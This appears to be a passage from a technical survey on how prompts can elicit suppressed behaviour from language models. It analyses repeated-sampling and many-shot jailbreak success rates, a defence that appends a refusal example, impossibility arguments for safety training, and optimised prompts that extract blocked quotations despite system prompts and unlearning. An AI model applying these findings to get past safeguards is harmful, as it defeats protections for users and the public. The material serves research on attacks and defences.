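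Repeated sampling has a much weaker requirement, which is only that the reply has a nonzero probability. Almost any model would therefore eventually produce any given reply if sampled endlessly. For most replies this doesn't matter in practice, because nobody could sample that many times.

A user can also combine the two methods. The table shows how many attempts give an even chance of success if $P_-$ always shows the behaviour, $P_+$ never does, and each bad sentence in the prompt multiplies the odds of $P_-$ by 90.

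| Bad sentences in the prompt | Attempts if α = 10⁻⁶ | Attempts if α = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 693,000 | 693 billion |
| 1 | 7,700 | 7.7 billion |
| 2 | 86 | 86 million |
| 3 | 2 | 951,000 |
| 4 | 1 | 10,600 |
| 5 | 1 | 118 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 |

While $P_-$ is still rare, adding one more bad sentence to the prompt reduces the number of attempts the user needs by about 99%. If the undesired behaviour does form a component of this kind, limiting the number of attempts therefore gives little protection against a user who can write a slightly longer prompt.

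These calculations use one probability for all requests, but in practice some requests are far harder than others. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), which studies models that try a problem repeatedly, accounts for this by averaging the formula above over the probabilities of different problems. The average behaves quite differently from any single problem. Suppose half of all requests succeed with a probability of 0.1 per attempt and the other half with a probability of 0.0001. After 100 attempts at each request, about 50% still fail, nearly all of them from the harder half. After 10,000 attempts, 18% still fail.

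For a single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the average of this chance over many problems can shrink much more slowly, following a power law, if enough of the problems have very small success probabilities. Its data on leading AI systems and 159 harmful requests fit this pattern.

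Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that there is a fixed power law. In tests on open models with 3 to 9 billion weights, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred, whereas in a true power law it would stay constant. Other researchers had reported that the power law eventually becomes an exponential. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of test requests. After enough attempts, only the hardest request in the set still matters, and the chance that every attempt at it has failed falls exponentially.

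On either account, an average success rate is a poor guide to individual requests. An average of one in a million per attempt could mean that one request in a thousand has a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding on each attempt, while the rest never succeed. That one request would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 693 attempts.

Repeated attempts also make it more likely that an automated judge will report a false success. When people checked replies from one model that Biroli tested, they found that only 14% of the replies flagged by one judge were harmful, compared with 79% for another judge. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, 693 attempts on a model that never gives harmful replies have a 50% chance of producing at least one reported success.

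### A safe example after the user's prompt

A deployer can also add text after the user's prompt. Chen and colleagues appended one fixed exchange in which a user makes a harmful request and the model refuses. They tested it against prompts containing dozens of harmful examples, and compared three positions for the exchange on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. The table gives the attack's success rates and the change in log-odds that each implies.

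| Position of the safe exchange | Attack success | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | – |
| Start of the prompt | 58.0% | −0.23 |
| Among the harmful examples | 42.5% | −0.86 |
| End, after the harmful request | 4.2% | −3.68 |

If each piece of text supplied a fixed amount of evidence, these positions would make no difference. The same exchange would shift the log-odds of every request equally wherever it stood, and the three success rates would be the same. Measured in log-odds, it was about 16 times as effective at the end as at the start. This rules out simple addition of the kind used in the worked example. (The paper gives 63.5% both as the rate with 32 harmful examples and as the peak at 64, so it is unclear which prompt length the undefended figure belongs to.)

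Chen and colleagues also report that the defence held as the number of harmful examples rose from 32 to 256, with attack success on the Llama model staying at about 4% or below. This is further but weak evidence against addition, under which enough examples should eventually outweigh a fixed amount of evidence. The undefended Llama model was most vulnerable at 64 examples, so adding more did not help the attack even without the defence. On Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, undefended success rose from 22.0% to 39.5%, which multiplies the odds by 2.3. Under simple addition, the defended rate could then rise from, say, 1.5% to 3.5%, which is the ceiling the paper reports for that model.

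The defence had little effect on ordinary use. Scores on general tests fell by less than one point, and the Llama model wrongly refused 9.2% of harmless requests in one test, up from 9.0%. But an automated classifier judged the attacks, and Chen and colleagues leave for future work broader tests against attackers who adapt to the defence.

Their explanation is that harmful examples act like a small amount of harmful fine-tuning, shifting the model's internal representation of the request, and that the safe exchange shifts it back. But Llama and Qwen process text from left to right, so an exchange placed after the request cannot change the representation of the request itself, only what the model computes afterwards. Their formula also simply adds the two shifts, which doesn't explain why the end of the prompt is special.

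The position test does not rule out the general mixture formula, because the formula uses the probability of the whole text under each source, and those probabilities can depend on order. A refusal may be very unlikely under $P_-$ after many harmful answers but not at the start. The later refusal would then be much stronger evidence for $P_+$.

This also makes text after the user's prompt different from a system prompt in a way that Theorem 2 doesn't address. The evidence from a system prompt is fixed before the user starts writing, but the evidence from a closing refusal can grow with the user's prompt if each harmful example makes a refusal less likely under $P_-$. If it grew as fast as the evidence from the examples, a longer prompt wouldn't help the user.

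## Which behaviours the argument covers

The theorems of Wolf and colleagues assume that the model's distribution is a mixture of an ill-behaved and a well-behaved component, that the ill-behaved component stays bad under every prompt, that its text keeps supplying evidence of which component produced it, and that every sentence has a behaviour score. The mixture assumption matters most, because it excludes some behaviours that have an ordinary, positive probability.

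### The mixture

A model that writes a bad sentence 1% of the time, whatever came before, fits the wording of the paper's abstract, but no prompt can change that rate. The same is true of the earlier example of a model that draws every token from the same distribution.

You can still force this model into the form of a mixture. Take texts of $N$ sentences, let $P_-$ produce only texts in which every sentence is bad, and let $P_+$ cover all the others. The starting weight of $P_-$ is then $0.01^N$, and after $k$ bad sentences its weight is

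$$\frac{0.01^N}{0.01^k} = 0.01^{N-k}$$

For texts of ten sentences, the weight starts at 10<sup>−20</sup>, reaches only 0.01 after nine bad sentences, and reaches 1 after the tenth, when the model has nothing left to write. Theorem 1 is consistent with this. Each bad sentence supplies about 4.6 units of evidence (ln 100), so it takes $N$ sentences to overcome the starting weight, and the tolerance terms make the guaranteed prompt longer than the text.

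The theorem is useful only if a single value of α works for texts of every length. In a mixture, every text $s$ then satisfies

$$P(s) \ge \alpha P_-(s)$$

The theorem requires the model to assign any bad text, however long, at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the ill-behaved source assigns it. The constant-rate model does not meet this condition, because its probability of producing $N$ bad sentences in a row falls below any fixed fraction as $N$ increases. The theorem therefore needs a persistent component, which is a source that has a fixed share of the model's distribution and keeps producing bad text indefinitely.

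Such a source is plausible for many behaviours because real documents have a consistent character. Someone who has written three abusive forum posts will probably write a fourth, and a model that predicts such documents well has to reflect that consistency.

Persistence can also be partial. Suppose the model in the earlier worked example, with α at one in a million, has a 20% chance after each sentence of drawing a new source with the original weights. The ill-behaved source then lasts five sentences on average, so no fixed share of the distribution is endless bad text, and the theorem doesn't apply. Four bad sentences in the prompt still raise the chance of a bad next sentence from 1% to 70%, but no prompt can raise it above about 72%. How far a prompt can shift the model depends on how well bad text predicts more bad text.

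### A component that stays bad under every prompt

Almost no real source of text would meet this premise. Even the most abusive forum contains some apologies, and if a prompt reproduced the beginning of one, the forum's next sentence would be polite. If the components are sources in the training data, as Wolf and colleagues suggest, the premise is probably false as written.

The proof relies on only part of this condition, because it uses the score of $P_-$ after a single prompt taken from $P_-$ itself. It would be enough if the ill-behaved source usually kept behaving badly after its own typical text, as an abusive forum probably does.

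Weakening the premise also weakens the theorem. A user often wants a bad reply to a particular request, which has to come after the bad text. The ill-behaved source might respond well to that request, perhaps because the people who wrote its text would have refused it too. The original premise rules this out, so the theorem covers any request, provided the user adds enough text to offset any evidence the request gives for $P_+$. Under the weaker premise, the theorem guarantees only that the model continues with the kind of bad text typical of the source.

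### Lasting distinguishability

Even the relaxed condition described earlier requires the total evidence to grow without limit. But after twenty insults, the well-behaved source may be as likely as $P_-$ to produce another. A further insult would then not be evidence for $P_-$, so the odds would stop changing.

This would not help the developer. If the well-behaved source, $P_+$, gives another insult a high probability, it is also likely to produce one. If $P_+$ continues to give bad sentences a low probability, each of them is evidence for $P_-$. Otherwise, $P_+$ has started to produce bad sentences itself.

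A short calculation makes this precise. Because $P(s) \ge \alpha P_-(s)$, the log-ratio of $P_-(s)$ to $P(s)$ can never exceed $\log(1/\alpha)$. Averaged over texts of $N$ sentences from $P_-$, this log-ratio is a sum of $N$ terms, one per sentence. Each term is the average KL divergence between the next-sentence distributions of $P_-$ and of the whole model. At least one term is therefore no larger than $\log(1/\alpha)/N$. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that limits how much two distributions can differ when their KL divergence is small, some text of fewer than $N$ sentences brings the model's average score to within

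$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\alpha)}{N}}$$

of the score of $P_-$. To come within ε of it, $N = 2\log(1/\alpha)/\varepsilon^2$ is enough.

This bound does not contain β. If α is one in a million and the tolerance is 0.1, it gives about 2,760 sentences, compared with 4.6 from Theorem 1 in the worked example. The guaranteed prompt therefore exists without lasting distinguishability, but it is short only with it. If the evidence fades too quickly to overcome a small α, the weight of $P_-$ stays low, but $P_+$ behaves like $P_-$ once the evidence has faded.

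### A score for single sentences

Many harmful texts contain no sentence that is bad by itself. A plan for a fraud, for example, may consist entirely of ordinary business advice. Conversely, an insult may be harmless in a novel. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is often ambiguous in practice. They suggest scoring paragraphs instead of sentences, and the proof still holds if this is done because it does not depend on the length of the unit.

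Longer units place greater demands on the ill-behaved component, $P_-$, which must succeed at the behaviour as well as attempt it. Suppose the behaviour is completing a harmful 50-step task, and even $P_-$ gets each step right only 95% of the time and never repairs a mistake. It then completes the task in 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or 7.7%, of its attempts. If a completed task scores −1 and any other reply +1, the average score of $P_-$ is +0.85. The theorem requires this average to be negative, so it does not cover this behaviour.

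The same mechanism could still bring the model's success rate close to 7.7%, and a user who could check the results would then have an even chance of succeeding at least once in nine attempts. But giving $P_-$ more weight can't make the model more capable than $P_-$. If $P_-$ got each step right 99% of the time, it would complete the task in 61% of its attempts, with an average score of −0.21, and the theorem would apply. An increase in ability can therefore make the theorem apply to long tasks even if the safeguard stays the same.

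### Copying, and behaviours absent from training

If a prompt contains a text and asks for it to be repeated, a model that copies reliably can output almost any text, including one that was not in its training data. Wolf and colleagues' score depends only on the sentence the model produces, so a copied insult gets the same score as one the model composed. The model needs no ill-behaved component to produce the insult this way, because a well-behaved component can also copy.

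If a model can copy text from its prompt, the claim that some prompt can elicit any text is nearly trivial. A bad output alone is also weak evidence of a learned behaviour, because the model may have copied it. When the model only copies, the user has supplied every word and gains nothing, so a test of a safeguard should measure what the reply adds to the prompt. In intermediate cases, such as translating a text or completing one that the prompt mostly contains, the prompt supplies part of the content and the model supplies the rest.

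The theorem doesn't apply to a behaviour whose α is zero, but it is hard to know which behaviours those are. Removing every example of a behaviour from the training data may not make its α zero, since a model might assemble the behaviour from other things it learned.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* includes a task in which the model has to label sentences about finance as positive, neutral or negative, but the examples in the prompt switch the labels' meanings around. Few training documents are likely to use this exact scheme, but many define their own terms through examples, so the model may have learned a broader behaviour that includes it. In that case, the relevant α is the weight of the broader behaviour, which cannot be found by counting examples of the narrow one in the training data.

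### Truncated sampling and finite context windows

Systems that discard unlikely tokens can reduce the probability of a rare reply to exactly zero. Suppose $P_-$ always begins its reply with one token (the bad token) and $P_+$ always begins with another, and the system keeps only the most likely tokens needed to cover 95% of the probability. In the worked example with α at one in a million, the bad token has a probability of 0.008 after two bad sentences, 0.42 after three and 0.985 after four. With the cut-off, the probabilities are 0, 0.42 and 1.

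Truncation therefore stops a user who relies on repeating a request, because a reply with zero probability never appears, but it doesn't stop one who writes a slightly longer prompt. The system discards tokens only when the model writes, so the prompt still has its full effect on the probabilities. After four bad sentences, truncation makes bad behaviour more likely, because the well-behaved token is now the unlikely one that the system discards. Wolf and colleagues say that the prompts in Theorem 1 also work when the system always picks the most likely token, because the whole model converges to $P_-$.

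Wolf and colleagues mention in a footnote that the texts can be limited to the length of the context window, in which case the guarantee holds only if the prompt fits. Based on their experiments with Llama models, they suggest values of 18 to 30 for $\log(1/\alpha)$ and 5 to 20 for β. With a tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives a prompt length of one to seven sentences, which fits in any modern context window. The window matters much more for behaviours whose evidence accumulates slowly. For example, a prompt of 2,760 sentences, the length given by the bound without β, would not have fitted into GPT-3's context window.

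### Whether real models update like the mixture

Nobody has isolated the two components in a real model, and Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no natural way to extract them". They report that the internal representations of LLaMA models cluster by whether the input shows good or bad behaviour. This suggests that the models can distinguish good behaviour from bad, but it doesn't show that their distribution over text is a weighted sum of the two components.

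Wolf and colleagues estimated β as 20 by comparing a version of Llama 2 13B chat that they had trained to behave badly, which stood in for $P_-$, with the unmodified chat model, which stood in for $P_+$. The KL divergence between the two stayed at about this level or higher as the text grew, which is evidence that they remain distinguishable. In another experiment, the divergence between a badly behaved model and Llama 2 13B chat fell towards zero within a few sentences. They interpret this as the whole model converging to $P_-$.

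The same unmodified model represents $P_+$ in one experiment and the complete mixture in the other. The divergence between the same two models on the same text cannot both stay high and vanish, so either the prompts or the badly behaved models must have differed between the experiments. An estimate of β from such experiments probably depends heavily on choices like these.

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested a stricter hypothesis, that in-context learning is Bayesian in the statistical sense. They examined the martingale property, the consistency condition mentioned earlier. Suppose a model is given 50 coin flips and predicts the probability of heads on the next one. If it first generates another 25 flips itself, its prediction should be the same on average, because the generated flips contain no new information.

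With 25 invented flips, most of the tested models were consistent with this property, although GPT-4 often was not. Violations became more common with 100 flips. All the models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed a similar test with normally distributed numbers, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed one with short descriptions of patients' symptoms and diseases. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian, though they used only small artificial datasets.

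The violation of the martingale property may be temporary in some uses. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in its context. Its average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. They point out that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient.

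Such violations don't contradict the general mixture formula, because its components can depend on order. But the test results do cast doubt on the simplified version used in the worked example, which assumes that sentences are independent and all supply the same kind of evidence.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models are not exactly Bayesian and ask how much accuracy the models lose as a result. After 256 examples, two Qwen2.5 models predicted random symbols almost as well as an exact Bayesian method, falling short by 0.011 to 0.039 bits per prediction.

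This is reassuring for ordinary prediction but is weak evidence about rare behaviours. In the worked example with α at one in a million, a predictor that left out the ill-behaved source would lose less than 0.00001 bits per sentence on average. Chlon and colleagues also blended 1% of uniform guessing into the models' predictions before scoring them, which limits the penalty for errors in very small probabilities. A model could therefore score very well on this measure without having the component the theorem requires.

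The theorem also assumes that evidence from earlier sentences keeps counting. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that models' predictions resembled Bayesian updating in which older evidence gradually loses weight. They showed models 100 coin flips, the first 50 from a coin that favoured heads and the rest from one that favoured tails. The best-fitting decay factor per flip ranged from 0.31 to 0.91, where 1 would mean no forgetting. It was 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.47 for the version fine-tuned to follow instructions. At 0.47, a flip four steps back has 5% of the weight of the latest one.

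Fading evidence could protect a model if its starting preference did not fade too. With a factor of 0.47, any number of equally strong sentences would provide at most 1.9 times the evidence of one. In the worked example this would be about 8.4 units, too little to overcome a starting weight of one in a million. But in the rule that Gupta and colleagues fitted, the starting preference fades at the same rate as the evidence. A long run of heads then makes the model nearly certain of heads, whatever it preferred at first, and forgetting makes it easier to switch. Whether the starting preference also fades for a behaviour that safety training has suppressed can't be determined from coin flips.

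The evidence is also mixed on whether larger models are closer to Bayesian updating. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable models from five families updated more consistently with the theorem, but it covers only models without fine-tuning. Gupta and colleagues found no such benefit in the Pythia family, whose largest model (12 billion weights) mostly did worse than the smaller ones. Falck and colleagues found that GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 on the coin flips, and GPT-3.5 did worse than the older GPT-3. They suggest that instruction tuning may explain GPT-3's advantage.

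The most relevant evidence concerns behaviours that training has made rare. A two-concept model in *Belief Dynamics* closely predicts how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adopts undesirable personas as the number of examples in the prompt grows. But the researchers deliberately chose behaviours that they expected the model to adopt almost completely within 128 examples. The good fit supports using the mixture to describe behaviours that prompts are known to elicit, but it can't show how many other behaviours prompts can elicit.

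### An argument that does not use the mixture

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) argue that jailbreaks are unavoidable. Their argument assumes neither an ill-behaved source nor evidence that accumulates. They divide a prompt into a concept (its subject) and a query (the wording around it), and the user may change only the query. The model's output is a probability distribution over whole replies, each harmful or safe. A prompt counts as a jailbreak if the total probability of harmful replies reaches a chosen threshold, which can be low because the user can ask repeatedly.

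The argument relies on three main assumptions:

- The concept alone determines which replies are possible, and the query affects only their probabilities.
- Safety training leaves the harmful replies possible and does not make the model give every request the same answer.
- By changing the query, the user can move the output distribution a certain distance towards the harmful region.

Their second theorem concerns a model drawn at random from those that safety training might produce. The probability that the user can jailbreak it is at least

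$$1 - M V$$

Here $V$ is the fraction of all possible output distributions that are safe and too far from the harmful region for the user to reach it. Su and colleagues write $V$ as an approximation based on the normal distribution. $M$ is the highest density of trained models at any point in this out-of-reach region, relative to an even spread over all possible distributions. The bound holds because the share of models in a region cannot exceed its volume times the highest density there.

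If $V$ is 7% and the models are spread evenly, so that $M$ is 1, the user can jailbreak at least 93% of them. Safety training, however, aims to concentrate models in the out-of-reach region. If it puts all of them there, $M$ is at least 1/0.07, or about 14, and the bound is zero or less, which provides no information. Su and colleagues reply that the region is small, because a harmful subject allows many more harmful replies than developers could match with safe ones. This makes $V$ small, but without an independent limit on $M$ it doesn't establish that jailbreaks are inevitable.

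Su and colleagues argue that harmful replies survive RLHF because of how developers usually carry it out. The training rewards good replies but also penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier distribution, measured by KL divergence. The best solution under this penalty can make a harmful reply extremely improbable but never impossible. They therefore changed the penalty for harmful requests so that it compares the trained model with the earlier model's replies to a safer version of the request. This reduced the success rate of attacks modestly, but the rate remained high. Averaged over many attacks, it fell from 42.0% to 37.0% on one set of harmful requests and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another.

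Su and colleagues' argument supports the general conclusion without relying on the mixture, but it assumes much of what Wolf and colleagues try to derive. In the mixture account, the odds rule explains why a prompt can change the output and gives a length sufficient to do so. Su and colleagues assume that a user can move the output by a given distance, and their theorem doesn't establish how long the prompt must be or how that distance depends on the model.

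## How much a short prompt can change a transformer's output

You can also study the power of prompts without assuming a mixture, by asking which outputs a prompt of at most $k$ tokens can make a particular model produce. Part of the answer comes from automatic searches for prompts, and the rest comes from proofs about transformers, the type of neural network that most current language models use.

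### Reachable outputs

The question comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies whether inputs can steer a system, such as an aircraft, into a desired state. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) applies it to language models. The paper calls a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some prompt makes the model produce that sentence almost surely. It counts a sentence as meaningful if someone could assemble it from pieces of text on the internet.

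Soatto and colleagues' proof that a model is controllable needs a strong condition. With the rest of the context fixed, changing the token at one particular position must be able to make the model output any token in the vocabulary next, and each output token must come from a different input token. They do not show that trained models meet this condition. They postulate that a well-trained model has a suitable input for every meaningful output, which is close to assuming the conclusion. They also argue that designers can add safeguards that keep a model away from undesirable states.

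Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, drop the restriction to meaningful text and measure how often prompts succeed. They start from an existing text $x_0$ and a desired output $y$. The output is reachable if some prompt, placed before $x_0$, makes the model continue $x_0$ with $y$ under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. This is much stricter than requiring $y$ to have positive probability, because every token of $y$ must be the most likely one at its position.

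Let $R^k(x_0)$ be the set of outputs that prompts of at most $k$ tokens can reach. A model is $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable on a collection of pairs $(x_0, y)$ if, for a pair drawn from it,

$$\Pr\big[\,y \notin R^k(x_0)\,\big] \le \epsilon$$

For example, a model is 10-0.05 controllable on a set of 1,000 pairs if prompts of at most ten tokens produce the desired output for at least 950 of those pairs. The measure depends on the pairs as well as the model, so the same model can score well on plausible continuations and badly on strange ones.

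### How often ten tokens were enough

Bhargava and colleagues tested three open models: Falcon-7b and Llama-7b, with about 7 billion weights each, and Falcon-40b, with about 40 billion. The existing texts were passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia articles, and the desired output was always a single token. The table shows how often an automatic search found a prompt of at most ten tokens that produced this token.

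| Desired next token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true next token in the article | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| One of the model's 75 likeliest tokens | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| A token drawn evenly from all likelihood ranks | 46.4% | – | – |

The first row covers 5,000 cases for each smaller model and 500 for Falcon-40b. Its result is the least surprising, since a model often gives the true next token a high probability anyway. The second row covers 1,875 cases for each smaller model and 750 for Falcon-40b, but these came from only 25 and 10 passages respectively. The third row covers 616 cases.

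For the 286 unlikely tokens in the third row that the search reached, the prompt length needed hardly depended on how unlikely the token was originally. Some of the least likely tokens in the vocabulary became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. This is some evidence against the idea that a less probable output needs a longer prompt, but it doesn't contradict the logarithmic formula of Wolf and colleagues, which is only an upper bound.

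The starting probability did matter for whether ten tokens were enough. On Falcon-7b, the search reached 89% of the 75 likeliest tokens (roughly the top 0.1% of the vocabulary), but only 46% of tokens drawn from all ranks. The comparison of lengths leaves out tokens the search failed to reach, some of which may need long prompts. An appendix reports that tokens above a certain starting probability never needed a long prompt. A high starting probability therefore seems to guarantee that a short prompt exists, though unlikely tokens do not always need long ones.

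In the tests where the target was the true next token, the share of failures fell roughly exponentially as the permitted prompt length grew, so each extra token removed a similar fraction of the remaining failures. Bhargava and colleagues leave open whether this continues beyond ten tokens.

A failed search is weak evidence that no working prompt exists. Falcon's vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens allows roughly 10<sup>48</sup> prompts of ten tokens, and the search tried a tiny fraction of them. The percentages are therefore lower bounds on what is reachable.

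The results also don't show that a short prompt can elicit a behaviour. One surprising token may lead to an ordinary sentence, and to control a longer output, the prompt must influence every later token too. The three models date from 2023 and had no safety training, so the experiments can't show whether such training makes the required prompts longer. Bhargava and colleagues mention that other researchers have used automatically optimised strings to make safety-trained models produce objectionable content.

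### Why most long strings are out of reach

Under greedy decoding, each prompt produces exactly one output. A vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows $V^k$ prompts of $k$ tokens, so these prompts can produce at most $V^k$ of the $V^N$ possible strings of $N$ tokens. If $V$ is 50,000, ten-token prompts can produce at most about one in 10<sup>47</sup> of the strings of 20 tokens. Allowing shorter prompts as well hardly changes this. The limit applies to every model, however it was trained.

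Real models can fall short even of this limit. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, gave LLaMA-7B each of its 32,000 tokens as a prompt and got only 24,426 different completions. Soatto and colleagues' condition would require 32,000 different next tokens, so the model doesn't meet it, at least for one-token prompts.

Random sampling relaxes the limit only slightly. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a version of the limit that requires the prompt to make the desired reply reasonably probable. The probabilities of all replies to a given prompt add up to one, so at most 100 replies can have a probability of 1% or more. In the example above, accepting a 1% chance of success therefore raises the limit from one in 10<sup>47</sup> strings to one in 10<sup>45</sup>.

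The counting limit is much tighter when one prompt must control the replies to many inputs, as a chatbot's system prompt does. Suppose the user sends one token and the model answers with one token. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^V$ ways to assign an answer to every possible input, but a one-token system prompt can select at most $V$ of them.

Counting gives a weaker limit for texts that people might want, since nearly all strings of 20 random tokens are gibberish. Suppose ordinary prose has about 20 plausible options for each next token. There are then about 10<sup>26</sup> plausible texts of 20 tokens, far fewer than the 10<sup>47</sup> ten-token prompts, so there are enough prompts for each text to have its own. Under this assumption, plausible texts outnumber the prompts only when they are at least about 37 tokens long, and only then must some of them have no ten-token prompt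 that produces them.

Eliciting a behaviour is even easier than eliciting a specific string, because many different strings count as showing the behaviour. The counting limit may apply when someone wants a model to recite a particular document, but an insult can be worded in many ways.

### Short prompts as evidence of memorisation

A prompt that is much shorter than the text it elicits cannot have supplied all of the text, so the model must have supplied the rest. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, use this to test whether a model has memorised a passage from its training data. For a text $y$, they search for the shortest prompt $x^*$ whose greedy output is exactly $y$ and compute

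$$\text{compression ratio} = \frac{\text{tokens in } y}{\text{tokens in } x^*}$$

Under this test, a text counts as memorised if the ratio is above one. A prompt that contains the text and asks for a copy gives a ratio below one, so it does not pass.

The tests mainly used Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. The search never found a prompt shorter than the target text when the target was one of 100 random token sequences or a sentence from a news article published after the models' training. For famous quotations, it found a shorter prompt almost half the time on the Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights. The success rate for Wikipedia sentences from the training data was between these two results. Larger models memorised more of the quotations.

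The result for random sequences follows almost entirely from counting. With a vocabulary of 50,000, only about one string in 50,000 can have a prompt shorter than itself, so a sample of 100 would almost certainly contain none, whatever the model had learned. The news sentences are better evidence, because there are plenty of short prompts available for ordinary prose. The search gives only an upper bound on the shortest length, so it may have missed some of these prompts. A second search method performed slightly worse but produced the same pattern across the four kinds of text.

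A short prompt can also elicit text that a safeguard is meant to block. Schwarzschild and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-chat a system prompt that told it not to provide famous quotations. The model refused ordinary requests for them, but an optimised prompt could still elicit a particular quotation, using nearly the same number of tokens as without the system prompt.

They found something similar after unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget specific material. In one experiment, they trained Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on 4,000 questions and answers about fictional authors, then trained it to forget 5% of them. After 16 steps of unlearning, the model could no longer complete any of the targeted answers exactly, but a considerable share could still be elicited by a prompt shorter than the answer. In another test, adversarial prompts that contained no information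 about the true answers elicited 57% of a set of answers about Harry Potter from Llama 2, and 50% from a version that other researchers had trained to forget the books.

The ratio can wrongly suggest memorisation when a simple rule generates the text. A request to count from 1 to 1,000 is far shorter than the reply, though the model may not have memorised that exact sequence. Schwarzschild and colleagues exclude such prompts because they are mainly interested in copyright in creative works.

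### What a prompt cannot change in an attention layer

The counting limit does not depend on the model's internal workings. Other limits come from how a transformer combines a prompt with the text that follows it.

A transformer represents every token as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through many layers. In an attention layer, each position receives a weighted average of vectors computed from the positions it can attend to. A softmax converts scores for how well each pair of positions matches into weights that are positive and add up to one.

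Petrov and colleagues examined what happens when someone places a prefix before the text. Let $A_{ij}$ be the attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$ without the prefix, and let $a_i$ be the share of its attention that goes to the prefix once there is one. The attention to position $j$ then becomes

$$A'_{ij} = (1-a_i)\,A_{ij}$$

Suppose a position splits its attention between three words, giving them 60%, 30% and 10%. If a prefix takes half the attention, the words receive 30%, 15% and 5%. The first word still gets twice as much as the second. No prefix can change this ratio, but fine-tuning can, because it changes the weights that produce the attention scores.

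The effect on the layer's output is similarly limited. If $t_i$ is the output at position $i$ without the prefix, the new output is

$$t'_i = a_i\,v + (1-a_i)\,t_i$$

If the prefix is a single vector, $v$ doesn't depend on the rest of the text, so the prefix can only move the output towards that fixed vector. A longer prefix can move the output in more directions, but in Petrov and colleagues' tests the attention within such prefixes stayed almost constant, so $v$ still varied little.

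The same formulas cover soft prompts, where a developer optimises the input vectors directly instead of choosing tokens, and prefix-tuning, where the developer does this at every layer. Both allow inputs that no sequence of tokens could produce, so any limit on what they can do also applies to ordinary prompts.

In a small experiment, Petrov and colleagues trained a transformer with one attention head to sort numbers in ascending order. Fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order, but prefix-tuning failed, and the model kept attending to the smallest numbers first. They conclude that prompts and prefixes can elicit or combine skills a model learned in training but cannot teach it a completely new task that needs new attention patterns.

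The formulas don't fully support this conclusion, because they assume that the vectors for the text enter the layer unchanged, which is certain only in the first layer. The prefix shifts the first layer's output, so the second layer receives different vectors and may divide its attention differently. A prompt can therefore have effects in a deep transformer that are impossible in a single layer.

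Other researchers have found tasks that prompting cannot teach a model whose weights are fixed. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs a dataset that no soft prompt can teach to a fixed one-layer transformer. Two of its examples share a token, and the prompt cannot set the outputs for that token independently. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) treat a trained model as a Bayesian predictor and conclude that some limits of prompting can be overcome only by changing the weights.

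### The self-attention theorem

Bhargava and colleagues give a minimum number of tokens below which a prompt cannot make an attention layer produce a particular output.

With no prompt, part of the layer's output at position $i$ may lie in the direction of the desired output. The rest, which has length $r_i$, is at right angles to that direction. The prompt has to cancel this perpendicular part to produce the desired output.

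The prompt's ability to do so depends on how much attention it can attract and how large its vectors are. Before the softmax divides by their total, the attention weights are exponentials of the matching scores. Let $g_i$ be the sum of these exponentials for the existing text, $e^c$ the largest possible exponential for one prompt token, and $M$ the greatest length of the vector that a prompt token can contribute to the average. The desired output is unreachable if, at any position,

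$$r_i > k\,\frac{e^c M}{g_i}$$

The threshold on the right grows linearly with the number of prompt tokens $k$.

The proof compares the most the prompt can contribute with the least that remains of the existing text's contribution. A prompt of $k$ tokens can take at most a share $ke^c/(g_i+ke^c)$ of the attention, so its contribution has length at most $Mke^c/(g_i+ke^c)$. The existing text keeps at least a share $g_i/(g_i+ke^c)$, which leaves a remainder of length at least $r_ig_i/(g_i+ke^c)$ to cancel. Cancellation is impossible if the remainder is longer than the prompt's contribution, which is guaranteed when $r_ig_i > Mke^c$. Rearranging this inequality gives the threshold.

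Suppose $g_i$ is 20, $e^c$ is 2 and $M$ is 1. Each prompt token then adds 0.1 to the threshold. If $r_i$ is 0.75, no prompt of seven tokens can reach the desired output, because the threshold is only 0.7. With eight tokens it is 0.8, and the theorem no longer excludes success. (The paper's appendix suggests that a larger $g_i$ may make outputs easier to reach, but the formula implies the opposite: it lowers the threshold, so the theorem rules out more outputs.)

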